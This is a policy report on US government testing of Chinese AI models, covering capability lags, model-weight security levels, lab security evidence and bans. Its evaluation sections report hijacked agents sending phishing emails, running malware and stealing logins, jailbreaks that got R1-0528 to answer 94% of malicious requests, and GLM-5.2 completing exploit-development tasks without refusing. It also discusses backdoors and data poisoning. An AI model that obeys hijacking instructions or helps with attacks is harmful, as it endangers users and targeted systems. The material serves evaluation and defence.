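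CAISI's safeguard tests include 30 openly malicious cyber requests. It first sends them as written, then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, wordings designed to get around a model's refusals. When it tests for censorship, it counts the Communist Party talking points that the model's answers agree with. It compares costs by adding up the token charges on tasks that both models solved.

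### What the evaluations found

| Chinese model | Published | American models in the comparison | A main capability result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than V3.1 | Not given in months in the announcement |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | 40% on Cybench, a hacking test, against 73.5% for GPT-5 | Not given in months |
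| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | 44% on PortBench, a programming test, against 78% for GPT-5.5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks | About 6 months overall and 4 on cyber tasks, judging by release dates |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | The most capable American cyber models | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 | Not given in months |

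The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek used 19 benchmarks. NIST reports that agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were 12 times as likely as agents running on American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

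CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics, but the test results were more mixed. The two models tied at 40% on Cybench, one of the two cyber tests, while on the other, CVE-Bench, Kimi scored 50.5% to V3.1's 36.7%. Kimi also narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests. Its censorship depended heavily on language. It agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese but only 7% in English, so testers who used only English would have missed most of the censorship.

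GLM-5.2 did much better on security than the DeepSeek models of 2025. None of the public attacks in CAISI's tests could hijack it, but CAISI's tailored attacks succeeded more easily against it than against closed American models. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused to continue when CAISI gave it ten tasks in developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

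A weaker model that complies with harmful requests can be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses them. CAISI therefore has good reason to publish safeguard results alongside capability results. Its page on DeepSeek V4 Pro has no safeguard or hijacking results, so readers cannot tell from it whether DeepSeek had fixed the previous year's faults.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to attack. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for two of the strongest closed models. In 41 exploit tasks, K3 never gained full control of a target, while the best models did so in an average of 20. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone directed it and gave it initial access. But the simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately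 built with a route for the attacker, so these results probably overstate the danger to a well-run company.

### Turning a score gap into months

A raw score cannot tell an official how far behind a lab is in time. CAISI first combines the results of many tests with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who take exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

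p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model has an even chance of solving a task when its ability (θ) equals the task's difficulty (δ). CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results, then puts the models on a scale where a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task.

On this scale, CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would therefore have about a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 about a 93% chance.

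The simplest way to turn this into a lag is to find an earlier American model with a similar score. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before. The other way is to draw a trend line through the leading American models and calculate how long ago it passed the Chinese model's score:

lag = score gap ÷ points gained per year.

If an index rises 15 points a year and a Chinese model is 5 points behind, the lag is four months. If the index rose only 10 points a year, the same gap would be a six-month lag. Faster American progress therefore makes a fixed gap look shorter in months, even though the Chinese model is no closer in ability.

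In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published its own estimate that two leading Chinese open-weight models trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks. It warned against extending this finding to other abilities. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 support the warning, because the model matched an American model from four months earlier on cyber tasks but one from six months earlier overall.

An eight-month lag compares the Chinese model with past American progress. The Chinese lab might improve faster or slower than that, so it may not match today's best American model in eight months. The lag is also not enough to determine what a government should do. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would let the United States slow its own AI development, and nobody had a clear answer.

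### How the choice of tests changes the lag

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI's put it level with one that was eight months old. Most of the difference comes from three tests that DeepSeek's report did not include:

| Test | Ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
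| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% (estimated from a sample) | 46% | 71% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |

DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's nine benchmarks, all four in science or mathematics, but finished 199 points behind it overall. A government that cares mainly about scientific work might conclude that the gap is small, while for one worried about hacking, the gap might be larger than the overall score suggests.

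A government, like a developer, can choose tests that favor its own model. CAISI says it committed to its overall set of tests in advance and did not select them by their results. It also gives each subject equal weight, so a large number of mathematics tests cannot outweigh one on reasoning. These are good precautions against bias, but the choice of subjects can still affect the result, even unintentionally.

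The set of tests has also changed. The GLM-5.2 assessment has no test of abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek V4 Pro's weakest subjects, and it adds a new test of exploit development. These changes may partly explain the apparent fall in the lag from eight months to about six. On the eight tests for which CAISI gives figures for both models, GLM-5.2 was usually only slightly ahead, and it was slightly behind on PortBench. CAISI could settle the question by recalculating both lags with the same tests.

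CAISI's published margins of error cover uncertainty about scores on the chosen tests, but not the effect of choosing different tests. The margins for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 were 28 points each. If the errors were independent, the 460-point gap between the two models would have a margin of about 40 points. Another sensible set of tests could move the gap by much more than that.

CAISI uses unpublished tests mainly because a model may have seen public ones during training. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests with the centre, likewise told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests too well. CAISI considers PortBench uncontaminated because it is unpublished, but this also prevents outsiders from checking it for faulty or unfair questions. CAISI has promised a detailed description, which would help, and it could also let an independent group examine the questions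 in confidence.

Test settings can also affect scores. CAISI used a special mathematics prompt from Z.ai for GLM-5.2, and the model's scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI was right to use the prompt because it wanted to measure the model's best performance. On ExploitBench, the exploit development test, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint assessment with UK AISI two weeks later. That difference is about a third of Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 in the joint assessment, so small leads deserve caution.

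Unreleased models also make it harder to compare labs. If an American lab spends six months checking a model before releasing it, while a Chinese lab publishes its best model at once, a comparison by release date would understate the American lead by several months. It could also overstate the lead if a Chinese developer kept its strongest model for itself or for the state. Testers need intelligence or inside access to measure the gap between labs, because tests of published models measure only the gap between products.

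### Disputes over fairness

In NIST's announcement of the first evaluation, Lutnick called it a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) drew attention to the word "adversary". Such a triumphant political statement from a minister gives foreign readers a reason to doubt the scores, even if they are accurate. CAISI's later publications are more restrained, and some of their findings favour the Chinese models. For example, CAISI said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Z.ai released it.

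The findings on cost have also changed in China's favour. In 2025, GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar results, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). In 2026, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI used only one American model for this comparison and excluded the more expensive ones, against which DeepSeek would probably have looked even cheaper.

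However, these costs depend on how people use the models. DeepSeek charged more than OpenAI for new input ($1.74 against $0.75 per million tokens) but less for output and for input the system had recently processed. An agent that keeps rereading the same files would benefit from DeepSeek's prices, while a program that reads thousands of new documents and writes one-word labels might be cheaper to run on GPT-5.4 mini.

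Critics also ask whether the security faults are specific to Chinese models. CAISI itself says that hijacking threatens any agent that reads outside material. The Chinese safety company Fangcun AI found problems in a later DeepSeek model, and its chief executive said in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that they were common to large models rather than specific to DeepSeek. Both the company and the state-run newspaper have reasons to defend Chinese AI, but the objection deserves an answer.

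In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters that their developers run around them, but tested the Chinese models without any. CAISI's reason is that this matches what users get, since someone who downloads a model and runs it at home gets only the model. This is the right comparison for a department deciding which product to install. It does not show whether Chinese developers train their models less carefully, because an American open-weight model would also come without filters, and its users could also remove its refusals.

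A fairer test of that claim would compare Chinese and American open-weight models under the same conditions. The 2025 evaluation included an American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, but NIST's announcement gives a single jailbreak figure for all the American reference models. GLM-5.2 resisted the public hijacking attacks, which is evidence that Chinese origin alone does not make a model easy to hijack.

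Censorship is harder to measure because testers must decide which answers count as biased. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes tests in which the company Vals AI put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models in several languages. Some Chinese models criticised their government freely. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and cited extensive documentation. But Ozerov's measure of "pro-China lean" includes describing the government in terms that are positive from a Western liberal-democratic point of view, so it may count some accurate praise as bias. The 2025 CAISI finding is a better basis for a warning because it concerned only inaccurate and misleading narratives.

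### A bill to make the work permanent

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's work into law. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated June 22, would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. In late November, NIST's website still used the administration's name for the centre, which suggests that the bill had not become law. Like the defence bill, it will lapse unless it is enacted before the new Congress convenes.

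The centre would have to evaluate advanced systems from developers in the United States and in foreign adversary countries, which the bill defines as the covered nations in defence procurement law. It would also compare American and adversary capabilities in an annual report to Congress, but it could not regulate anyone. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, let the centre hire up to 15 technical experts at special rates of pay, and expire after five years.

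Under the bill, only developers outside the adversary countries could sign voluntary testing agreements. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a draft from six days earlier, offered them to any capable developer. The limit has a security benefit, since officials who run classified tests with a company may reveal what they know and what worries them. But if DeepSeek discovered that one of its unreleased models was unusually good at designing pathogens, it could not arrange a joint test under the bill, and the centre might not see the model until everyone else did.

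The limit depends on where a developer is located, and the bill does not mention ownership, so a company based in Singapore but controlled from China could seem eligible. Congress could close this gap by extending the limit to companies under an adversary's control. A developer in a friendly country, such as a French lab, could sign an agreement, but the centre would have no specific duty to test its models unless the director judged them relevant.

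The bill is weaker than the Action Plan on publication because it says the director "may" publish evaluations but does not require it. The bill would also require publications to follow NIST's internal review procedures. That might protect the technical findings from political pressure, but it would not stop a commerce secretary from adding his own interpretation in a press release.

### Why a civilian body does the testing

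CAISI can publish its scores, so foreign researchers can repeat the public tests and point out mistakes. It can also work openly with foreign institutes, as it did with UK AISI on Kimi K3. Companies may be more willing to show an unreleased model to CAISI than to the NSA.

The centre may be becoming less independent of politics. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. According to the report, Lutnick had six months earlier invited two White House officials to help run the centre. The report relies on unnamed officials. If it is correct, test results may reach the president's advisers faster, but critics will have more reason to suspect that politics influences what the centre tests and publishes.

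A defence body could add knowledge that CAISI lacks. For example, intelligence officers might learn that the Chinese navy was using an altered version of a public model, obtain a copy, and test it on the planning tasks the navy intended it for. They might also know which contractors or weapons interested a foreign service, and test whether those names triggered a backdoor. CAISI's public tests of mathematics and programming would reveal little about how well a model performs those planning tasks or whether it has such a backdoor.

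NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre the lead on unclassified evaluations of security risks, in coordination with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The civilian testers should publish a common set of results, and the defence agencies should add classified tests where they have special knowledge. The Pentagon's model assessment team can already reuse other agencies' results. But if the classified tests contradicted the public ones, for instance by exposing a backdoor in a model that had done well, someone would have to decide how much to tell the businesses and foreign governments using the model. H.R. 9363 would require the centre to consult the defence secretary and the intelligence agencies, but it has no rule for that decision.

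## Assessing a foreign lab's security practices from outside

CAISI can measure what a Chinese model does without learning how well its developer guards its servers. Governments need to know both, because thieves could steal a dangerous unreleased model from a poorly defended lab. If an American partner shares secrets with an allied lab, thieves could also steal them there. At least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked by 2024, according to the American research institute RAND (2024), which cites reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

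An intruder who can change files could also plant a backdoor in a model before its developer publishes it. Users can check that their download matches the published file, but that check won't detect a backdoor planted before publication.

Hackers can download DeepSeek's open-weight models. The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* reports that the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found groups affiliated with the Chinese government using the models to write exploits and map a company's network. But DeepSeek still has to protect its unreleased models, its research methods, its users' data, and the integrity of the files it publishes.

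### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, gives analysts a common scale of security levels, each matched to a group of attackers. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. They divided attackers into five groups by resources and skill, and used the experts' estimates to score how feasible each attack was for each group, from 1 (least feasible) to 5. They generally placed a defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack that defence prevents. Each level also includes the defences from the levels below it.

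| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets indiscriminately | Access controls on sensitive assets; multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees and industrial spies | Software that lets staff use the weights but not easily copy them; two independent layers of security |
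| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights; eight independent layers |

The hardware limit at SL4 works because frontier models are large. If data can leave a storage system at only one megabyte per second, a thief needs more than 11 days to copy a one-terabyte model, which gives guards time to notice.

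A lab is only as secure as its weakest point. A well-guarded data centre is little help if an engineer has left another copy of the weights on an ordinary server. An outside analyst can therefore rule out a high level of security by finding one serious gap, but could confirm it only by checking every route of attack. This makes outside evidence much more useful for lowering an estimate of a lab's security than for raising it.

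RAND did not intend the levels as a compliance standard, and its experts disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. RAND concluded in 2024 that no organisation could yet achieve SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* likewise puts current best practice at frontier developers below SL5. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later paper by RAND's lead author, Nevo, proposes a national effort to reach it.

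The original levels cover only the theft of weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes five similar levels for research know-how, such as an efficient training method. Know-how is harder to protect than weights because an employee can give it away in a short conversation. The paper's main recommendation is to divide the knowledge so that few people know a whole method.

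*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers sabotage as well as theft. The draft describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years and up to $1 billion. To guard against data poisoning, a lab would hold all outside data in an isolated area until software and human reviewers had checked it. The drafters admit that the best available checks are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, so a lab could follow the whole draft and still train on poisoned data.

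### What outsiders can learn

An analyst can learn what a lab has promised from its published safety framework, but the framework does not prove that the lab has kept those promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve such frameworks, including their commitments on protecting model weights, but none is from a Chinese developer.

Exposed servers are better evidence because researchers can observe them directly. They show that a particular system was open on a particular day. However, researchers look hardest at famous companies, so an obscure lab with no reported failures may simply have attracted less attention.

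Job advertisements can suggest what a lab plans to build. If a lab sought engineers to run an isolated network for its weights, an analyst could infer that it was aiming for a high level of security, but not that it had achieved it. Research papers can reveal which hardware and software a lab uses, but they usually cover its models in more detail than its defences. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025), for example, describes a paper in the journal *Nature* in which DeepSeek examined the safety risks of its models. That paper helps an analyst judge how people could misuse the models, but not whether an intruder could reach the company's servers.

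Company filings are more credible than blog posts because a listed company can face penalties for misleading investors. But lawyers tend to fill these filings with general warnings about possible hacking, and a private company may not have to publish filings at all.

Domestic law shows what a state can demand of a lab. The US Department of Homeland Security argues that Chinese cyber and intelligence services have broad legal authority to access private companies' infrastructure, according to ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*. RAND similarly warns that labs will find it much harder to secure their weights where intelligence services use state power against domestic targets. Neither point proves that officials have entered a particular lab, and *USA zakazuje chińskiej AI. Stwarza "wiele rodzajów zagrożeń"*, from the Polish broadcaster TVN24, notes that the department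 described risks rather than confirmed breaches. The same state might also help a lab keep foreign spies out, so a lab that is open to its own government could still be well guarded against everyone else.

Classified intelligence can fill some of these gaps. An agency might intercept messages in which criminals discuss a lab's network, or its own hackers might break into the network. If they got in during a routine operation, the lab would probably be below SL4. If they failed, the agency would learn less, because another service might have better tools or a bribed employee. The agency would be reluctant to publish either result.

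### The evidence on DeepSeek

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without logging in. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys, and a visitor could have taken full control of it. According to Engadget's *Security researchers found a big hole in DeepSeek's security*, the researchers found it almost at once but did not know whom to tell, so they wrote to every email address and LinkedIn profile they could find. DeepSeek closed the database within 30 minutes.

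TRT World's *Trove of sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to open internet* reports that Wiz's technology chief thought others had probably found the exposed data too, though Engadget says there was no evidence of this. Tom's Guide's *Massive DeepSeek data leak exposes sensitive info for over 1 million users* is misleading about the scale, because Wiz counted log lines and one user can produce many.

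The exposed database did not meet RAND's SL1 requirement for access controls, one of its most basic measures. The lack of an obvious contact also suggests that DeepSeek had no effective programme for receiving vulnerability reports, which RAND expects at SL2. But the Wiz researchers stopped once they had confirmed the problem, so they did not establish whether an intruder could have reached unreleased weights. The evidence is also nearly two years old, and DeepSeek may have improved its security since.

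DeepSeek's published commitments are mostly about safety rather than security. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found that Chinese developers were making promises similar to those of their Western rivals. DeepSeek published a more specific policy on December 3, 2026. Inc. Russia reports that the company will place each model in one of three classes by comparing it with its competitors in four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.

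- L1 models are weaker than the best open-weight models in the relevant area, and DeepSeek can publish them after its standard checks.
- L2 models match or beat the best open-weight models but not the best closed ones. They need a further risk assessment and the approval of an internal ethics committee.
- L3 models match or beat the best closed models in at least one of the areas. DeepSeek will publish their weights only if it can demonstrate a sufficient margin of safety.

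DeepSeek will judge website access separately, so it could offer a model online while withholding the weights, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026).

This policy makes DeepSeek's security more important, because a withheld L3 model could be as valuable to a thief as a closed American model. A foreign government would therefore want to know which attackers DeepSeek could keep away from the model. This is a separate question from when DeepSeek would publish it.

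### What the ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most prominent comparison of Chinese and Western developers. Seven experts graded nine companies in July 2026, using public evidence and a voluntary survey. The institute is an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
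|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Z.ai (China) | D | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba (China) | D− | D− | No |
| DeepSeek (China) | D | F | No |
| xAI (US) | D | F | No |
| Mistral (France) | Not rated | F | No |

xAI and Mistral also failed, so the grades do not support a simple contrast between careful Western labs and careless Chinese ones. Fortune (2025) reported that in the previous edition, all five companies below the top three got a D or D−, including two American ones.

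The institute graded labs on matters such as tests for dangerous abilities and protection for whistleblowers, so an F in the index does not mean that a lab's servers are insecure. It says it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting their weights, because they rarely disclose this. It also stopped collecting evidence on June 3, six months before DeepSeek published its new policy.

### The evidence on Anthropic

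Outsiders know more about Anthropic, which has published a framework with commitments on model weight security and answered the institute's survey. Its deputy security chief contributed to the SL5 draft, although the draft states that contributors do not necessarily endorse it.

A foreign lab's actual security level is still uncertain. In the talk *Security*, published by the research group FAR.AI, a leader of the SL5 Task Force says that labs' current levels are not public and offers only an estimate. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, which would protect them from criminals and insiders but not from states. It also says that in April 2026 unauthorised users reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Reaching a model is different from copying its weights, but RAND expects an SL3 lab's suppliers to be as secure as the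 lab itself, so the incident is evidence against a firm SL3 rating.

An analyst who counted only reported incidents could rate Anthropic below a Chinese lab that had suffered worse breaches and concealed them.

### Secrecy or neglect

When a lab says nothing about its precautions, outsiders often cannot tell whether it is careless or just secretive. In September 2025 an unnamed source said that DeepSeek had tested its models for "frontier risks", according to South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says*. The article noted that Chinese companies do not announce such results. About three months later, DeepSeek released its V3.2 model without mentioning any safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the company for apparently skipping them, but acknowledged that it might have done them privately.

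When a lab publishes little about its security, the reason is hard to judge from outside, because describing its defences may help an attacker. RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) measures include restricting sensitive details of how a lab protects its weights, so a lab with very strong security might publish less than one with mediocre security.

How much an analyst should infer from a lab's silence about its security depends on how often careful labs stay silent. Suppose the analyst thinks a lab is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that 90% of careless labs publish nothing. If only 30% of careful labs publish nothing, silence raises the probability that the lab is careless to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If 80% of careful labs publish nothing, the probability rises only to about 53%.

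Chinese developers are probably closer to the second case. The Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only about 31 of 857 models (3.6%) from nine leading Chinese companies. The count covers safety tests rather than security, but it suggests that silence is normal and is therefore weak evidence about any one company. If other Chinese developers follow DeepSeek and publish policies, the silence of the rest will become stronger evidence.

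### Proposals for audits

Independent audits could help distinguish secrecy from neglect. Their supporters want auditors to see non-public records and examine the whole company, including its information security and how its managers make decisions about safety. The auditors could then publish only a security level, which would tell governments which attackers the lab could stop but not how its defences work. RAND recommends that an SL3 lab give an elite outside team access to its designs and code and have the team try to break in. Thiergart and colleagues base their draft on NIST's catalogue of security controls, which would make the draft easier to turn into an auditor's checklist.

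Agreeing on an auditor for a Chinese lab would be much harder. DeepSeek would have good reason to refuse one with ties to American intelligence, because a list of the lab's weaknesses would also show how to attack it. H.R. 9363, the bill to put CAISI's work into law, would also rule out voluntary testing agreements with developers in adversary countries. A Chinese auditor might gain access more easily, but foreign governments could doubt its independence. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun AI tested a DeepSeek model in October 2026 without the company's money or help. This avoided one source of bias, but Fangcun worked through DeepSeek's public service and so could not see the company's internal defences.

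A firm from a country that both governments trust might be acceptable as an auditor, especially if it examined American labs on the same terms. Without an agreement on audits, DeepSeek could still publish a contact for vulnerability reports and say which RAND security level it intends to meet for any model it withholds. Neither step would reveal much to an attacker, and outsiders could at least check whether the contact worked.

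## What follows from an assessment: bans, export controls and warnings

Section 1532 of the 2026 defence act bans DeepSeek from the Pentagon by name, without requiring anyone to first find a backdoor in its models or a weakness in its servers. Most of the other bans that Congress has passed or is considering also depend on a developer's name, its country or its place on a government list. Section 711 of S. 4615, the Senate committee's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027, would instead ban a model for what it does.

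### The Pentagon's ban

Congress has used the annual defence act to remove foreign technology from military supply chains for about a decade. The law firm Freshfields considers the 2019 ban on certain telecommunications equipment, associated with Huawei, the most notable example. Freshfields says section 1532 is aimed mainly at DeepSeek and its parent, High Flyer. According to ETO, the research group that runs the AGORA archive, the defence secretary had until January 17, 2026, 30 days after enactment, to remove the banned AI from the department's systems.

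The ban's reach beyond that family is less clear. AGORA's summary of the section defines "covered artificial intelligence" as AI from DeepSeek, High Flyer and entities associated with High Flyer, and "covered artificial intelligence companies" as those on specific government lists or subject to foreign influence. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes the ban as applying to both groups. Kraus thinks the secretary only has to consider issuing guidance about the second group. The separate definitions support Kraus, since Congress had little reason to write two if it wanted to treat both groups alike. On his reading, section 1532 alone would not stop an Air Force office from using Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

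According to Freshfields, a company falls into the second group if it is based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or if it is under "unmitigated" foreign ownership, control or influence. American security rules let a company reduce a foreign owner's influence, for example by putting American directors in charge of sensitive work. A developer in Singapore with Chinese investors might therefore avoid the label by changing how it is run.

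The test concerns who controls a company, which is a poor guide to where its model came from. An American start-up could download Kimi K3, train it further, sell it under a new name and still count as an American company. If the start-up had used a DeepSeek model, the Pentagon could argue that DeepSeek had developed the product, but the argument would be weaker the more the start-up had changed the model.

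The ban also applies to contractors. WilmerHale says that no contractor may use the banned tools, but ETO and Freshfields say the ban covers only work done under the department's contracts. Under the narrower rule, a shipbuilder could use DeepSeek to draft letters to its commercial customers but not to design a frigate for the department.

Only the defence secretary can grant waivers, and only case by case. The Congressional Research Service lists the grounds as research, training, evaluation, and military activities that support national security functions such as counterterrorism. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* adds "mission-critical functions", which an official could interpret broadly. But a military laboratory still needs a waiver before it can test a DeepSeek model for backdoors. If approval takes several months, DeepSeek may have released a newer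 model by the time the laboratory starts. The secretary could reduce the delay by approving a testing programme as a single case, if his lawyers agree that the law allows it.

### The intelligence agencies' ban

Section 6604 of the same act, which applies to U.S. intelligence agencies, is narrower. The DNI had 60 days, until mid-February 2026, to write guidelines requiring the removal of "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from national security systems. These are mainly systems that handle classified information or support intelligence and military operations, so the section does not cover every computer an agency owns. It does cover systems that contractors run for an agency.

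The word "application" clearly covers DeepSeek's chatbot, which sends users' questions to the company's servers, but it may not cover a copy of DeepSeek's weights that an agency downloads and runs on its own isolated computer. Running the weights this way carries much less privacy risk, but any backdoor in them would remain. The DNI could clarify whether the word covers weights by mentioning them in the guidelines.

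The guidelines must include exceptions for national security and research, and rules to limit the risk when an agency uses one. These exceptions are more convenient for testers than section 1532 because Congress did not require the DNI or anyone else to approve each case personally.

### Banning companies on a list

Section 612 of the U.S. Senate committee's bill would replace this narrow ban with a very broad one. DeepSeek would still be banned by name, and so would any product or service from a Chinese entity on one of three lists:

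- the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it;
- a Treasury Department list of companies tied to China's military, in which Americans may not invest;
- the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies.

The third list includes Alibaba and Tencent, according to Lau and colleagues, so the ban would cover Alibaba's AI models. It would also cover printers and video software made by listed companies. The government needs some evidence to put a company on any of these lists, but this evidence concerns matters such as military ties, so officials would not have to examine the company's models.

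The bill would give agencies no new deadline for this work. Section 612 changes the definition of what agencies must remove but keeps the old timetable, which ended in February 2026.

Another part of section 612 comes closer to requiring an assessment. The head of the FBI must now approve a recommendation before the bureau buys certain Chinese technology, and the bill would extend this rule to every intelligence agency. The rule would apply to companies partly owned by the Chinese government or "otherwise connected to" it, and to those that the DNI has identified as supporting the People's Liberation Army. Intelligence about a particular lab could therefore affect what agencies buy. But "otherwise connected to" is so vague that an official could apply it to almost any large Chinese company without such intelligence.

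### Banning a model for what it does

Section 711 would ban models that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, wherever the developer is based. A federal court could find that a model produces such content, or the head of an intelligence agency could confirm that it fails NIST's standard on such content. Agencies would then have 180 days to remove the model from their national security systems, unless they could add effective safeguards.

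| | Status | What triggers the ban | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 | Law | The developer is DeepSeek, High Flyer or an associate; possibly also other developers under a covered nation's control | Waivers from the defence secretary |
| Section 6604 | Law | The product is DeepSeek's application or a successor | National security and research |
| Section 612 | Proposal | The company is DeepSeek or is Chinese and on one of three lists | Same as section 6604 |
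| Section 711 | Proposal | A court or agency head finds that the model produces the banned images | Safeguards, or a waiver from the agency head |

Section 711 would also let an agency give the developer a chance to fix the problem. DeepSeek has no such chance under section 1532 or 6604, because those sections apply to the company whatever changes it makes. An agency head who waived section 711 would have to tell the intelligence committees within seven days, estimate the cost of using the model and describe a plan for adding safeguards.

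Congress could use the same design for sabotage by banning any model in which the NSA or CAISI confirms a backdoor and letting the developer apply for a new test after removing the backdoor. This would work well only for backdoors that testers find, and the main argument for banning by country is that testers can miss some.

### Whether a ban makes testing unnecessary

Supporters of banning models by country can argue that a clean test result is only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. Suppose an official thinks there is a 2% chance that a Chinese model contains a backdoor, and the available tests would find it 30% of the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls only to about 1.4%. The developer might also release a new version the following month, and the official would have to repeat the tests. A ban costs much less than testing, and the official's department loses little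 if American models are just as good for the job.

They can also argue that the danger comes from the Chinese state's power over the developer, which no test of a model can measure. For example, Beijing could order the developer to alter the next version of a model that is clean today.

These are good reasons not to install a Chinese model on a military network, even if it has passed every test. The department would still need to test Chinese models for other purposes. Chinese forces may use them in a war, and criminals can already download them. American businesses and allied governments are free to install them and need to know about faults that CAISI or the NSA could find. Someone also has to recognise a Chinese model when an American supplier sells it under another name, which requires knowing how the original behaves.

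A ban imposed without testing is also hard to end. Section 6604 has no expiry date and sets no condition that DeepSeek could meet to have the ban lifted. That may not matter much for DeepSeek, but if Congress extends such bans to more companies and countries, agencies could lose access to good products because of untested fears.

A government that is only deciding whether to buy a foreign model can ban it instead of testing it. But before deciding which technology to sell, the government needs to know how capable the foreign lab is, and it can't learn that from a ban.

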